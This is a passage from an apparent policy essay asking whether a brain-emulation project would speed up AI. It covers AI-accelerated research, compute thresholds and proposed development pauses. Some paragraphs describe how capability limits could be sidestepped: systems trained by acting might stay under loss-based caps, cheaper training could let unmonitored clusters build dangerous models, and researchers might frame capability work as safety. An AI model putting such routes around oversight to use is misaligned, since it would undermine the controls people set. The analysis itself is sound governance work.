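These gains seem to owe little to neuroscience. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) examines OpenAI's published curve of how well its models predict text before later training. He concludes that nearly all the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training and from models that reason step by step. Prediction itself then began to improve quickly again. The later stages rely on reinforcement learning, which draws on experiments on animal behaviour, but those experiments are decades old. Binder lists the more routine improvements, such as better ways to select training data and adjust weights, and finds no neuroscience in them.

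Company secrecy makes it impossible to confirm where the newest methods came from, but it would be surprising if brain research had been an important source. Anthropic and OpenAI developed them by running many experiments on their own models, and neither is publicly known to run a neuroscience programme on a comparable scale.

Rapid progress from other sources also reduces the time that a given discovery saves. Suppose that ordinary research makes training a times more efficient each year, and that a discovery about the brain makes it k times more efficient at a stroke. The discovery saves

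log k / log a years.

If a is 4, a value invented for illustration, ordinary research makes training four times more efficient each year, and a discovery that makes it ten times more efficient saves 1.7 years. If ordinary research then doubles its pace, making two years' progress in one, a becomes 16 and the same discovery saves ten months. To save five years, as in Binder's breakthrough scenario, a discovery would have to make training about 1,000 times more efficient at the slower pace and about a million times more efficient at the faster one.

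This comparison does not cover a rule for continual learning, which might give models an ability that efficiency gains alone could not. The rule's value would depend on how long developers would otherwise take to find a substitute.

### AI speeds up both kinds of research

AI research has sped up recently. The most detailed evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

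The figures are uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main measurement as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 times. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

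There is disagreement about the cause as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

If AI doubles the amount of research labour, progress is only 1.46 times as fast when computing power stays the same, but twice as fast when computing power also doubles. Once Tadepalli counts the extra computing power separately, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half.

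Whatever the cause, faster AI research makes a fixed contribution from neuroscience less important, while faster neuroscience makes the contribution larger. If AI research runs at a times its old speed and brain research at b times, the saving becomes

f × (C/N) × (b/a).

If a is 2, Binder's figure of 0.8 days falls to about half a day when b is 1.2 and rises to about four days when b is 10.

The value of b varies greatly between kinds of brain research. Laboratories still have to wait one to three months for neurons to mature in a dish, and weeks for the chemical treatment of a whole brain. AI can shorten the planning between these steps but not the steps themselves. But AI agents could do analysis without new experiments, by searching existing recordings and wiring maps for signs of a learning rule, writing each candidate as a program and testing it on a useful task. Researchers have already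 used language models this way to study simple choices made by animals.

This makes spillover from neuroscience as a whole more likely, but it doesn't necessarily make a new emulation project more dangerous. Much of the data is public, so a company could mine it whether or not anyone funded the project. The project would add to the danger mainly by recording what older datasets lack, such as the activity of many neurons and changes in their synapses while an animal learns a skill.

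### Insights that arrive too late

Binder's formula gives the same answer for any timeline because it spreads the benefits of neuroscience evenly over time. A breakthrough does not spread its benefits evenly, and it cannot bring AGI forward by five years if AGI is only three years away.

Suppose that a breakthrough has a chance h of happening in any given year and that AGI will otherwise arrive in T years, where T is no more than five. A breakthrough after t years saves at most the T − t years that remain. Averaged over all the possible dates, the expected saving from the whole of neuroscience is

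h × T² / 2.

With h at 2% and T at 3, the saving is 0.09 years, or 3% of the wait, compared with 10% in Binder's version. If developers also need two years to turn the discovery into a working system, only discoveries made in the first year can shorten the wait. The saving then falls to 0.01 years, or about four days. A $100 million project would account for about two hours of that.

Some forecasts leave even less time. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration METR found compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in its report. On that timeline, an emulation project begun in 2027 would have little effect on AI, because its first large dataset would arrive after superintelligence.

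Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, and there are good reasons not to rely on it. Most of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that such tasks may not represent more complex real-world work. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

The two-year delay in the example could also shrink. A team of AI agents might implement a published learning rule within days and test it at several scales within weeks. Late discoveries would then be more useful than in the past, when engineers took years to make convolutional networks practical. But faster adoption can't make up for data that nobody has collected yet.

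Short timelines therefore weaken the spillover objection, but they also weaken the case for emulation, since nobody would finish an emulation in time. The objection matters most if AGI takes decades, or if governments and companies deliberately delay it.

### What a pause would change

In 2026, several AI companies proposed slowing down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* supports a call by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pace frontier development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested "common limits" on how capable models may become. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limits would be based partly on loss, a model's error in predicting text before its later training.

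If such limits worked, they would slow ordinary AI research but might not affect brain research. Spillover would then make up a larger share of the remaining progress. The table shows how much sooner developers would reach a goal in AI if a project spent $1 billion a year on emulation until they got there. Under each set of rules, the goal is assumed to be ten years away without the project.

| Other AI progress | Saving if f is 3% | Saving if f is 10% |
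|---|---|---|
| Continues at full speed | 2.5 months | 8 months |
| Slows to 35% | 6 months | 17 months |
| Slows to 10% | 17 months | 32 months |

Here f is the share of progress that neuroscience contributes before the limits. In Tadepalli's model, the middle row corresponds to a rule that cuts computing power for research to a tenth, since 0.1^0.45 is about 0.35. The figures are upper estimates because they assume that neuroscience keeps contributing at full speed, but developers would need some computing power to test ideas from the brain. Even so, a large emulation project could undo a substantial part of a long slowdown.

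The size of the effect depends on whether the rules limit loss or capabilities. A limit on loss suits models that learn from text, but Kaplan points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. A system that learned mainly by acting, as animals do, might be very capable yet predict text badly, so it could stay within the limit indefinitely. A limit on capabilities would apply to it however it was trained.

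A discovery about the brain that made training ten times more efficient would also make limits on computing power even harder to enforce, because a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations would need only 10²⁵. McCandlish says that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss some strong models, and Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that if frontier models need so little computing power, unmonitored computing clusters may soon be large enough to train dangerous ones. Other commenters replied that the strongest models probably use more.

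A cap on the size of training runs would also change which discoveries are most useful. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, one technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A low cap would remove most of the benefit of such techniques. Animals learn a lot from limited experience, so a method based on the cortex might keep its advantage in small runs, but nobody has such a method to test.

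Byrnes has warned that a campaign against today's AI could help people who are looking for its successor. Researchers who want to replace large language models with something more powerful can tell campaigners that they dislike language models too. Byrnes says that almost everyone he can think of who does this kind of work already describes it in terms that sound like safety, such as "controllability" or "robustness". A company that studies the brain to make AI more efficient and more human-like could easily do the same. Anthropic has proposed measuring how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides up its computing power, but these measurements would not reveal such work at a start-up that did not publish them.

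A pause is also when emulation would be most useful. Binder thinks emulations could matter to safety mainly if a global moratorium held back AI for long enough to build them. He puts the chance that this happens and emulations are worth having at about 1%. He estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would bring emulation forward by about nine days. If a moratorium slowed other AI progress to a tenth of its normal pace, his formula would put the spillover to AI from the same money at about six days, nearly eight times his headline figure. The larger figure is the relevant one for anyone funding emulation in the hope of such a pause.

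Rules could reduce this risk by covering brain-derived methods from the start. Byrnes doubts that they could eliminate it, because stopping every new approach would mean shutting down basic AI-related research worldwide. Benson-Tilsen agrees that nobody can stop people from thinking about the subject, but argues that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could discourage them from sharing their findings and so delay AGI considerably.
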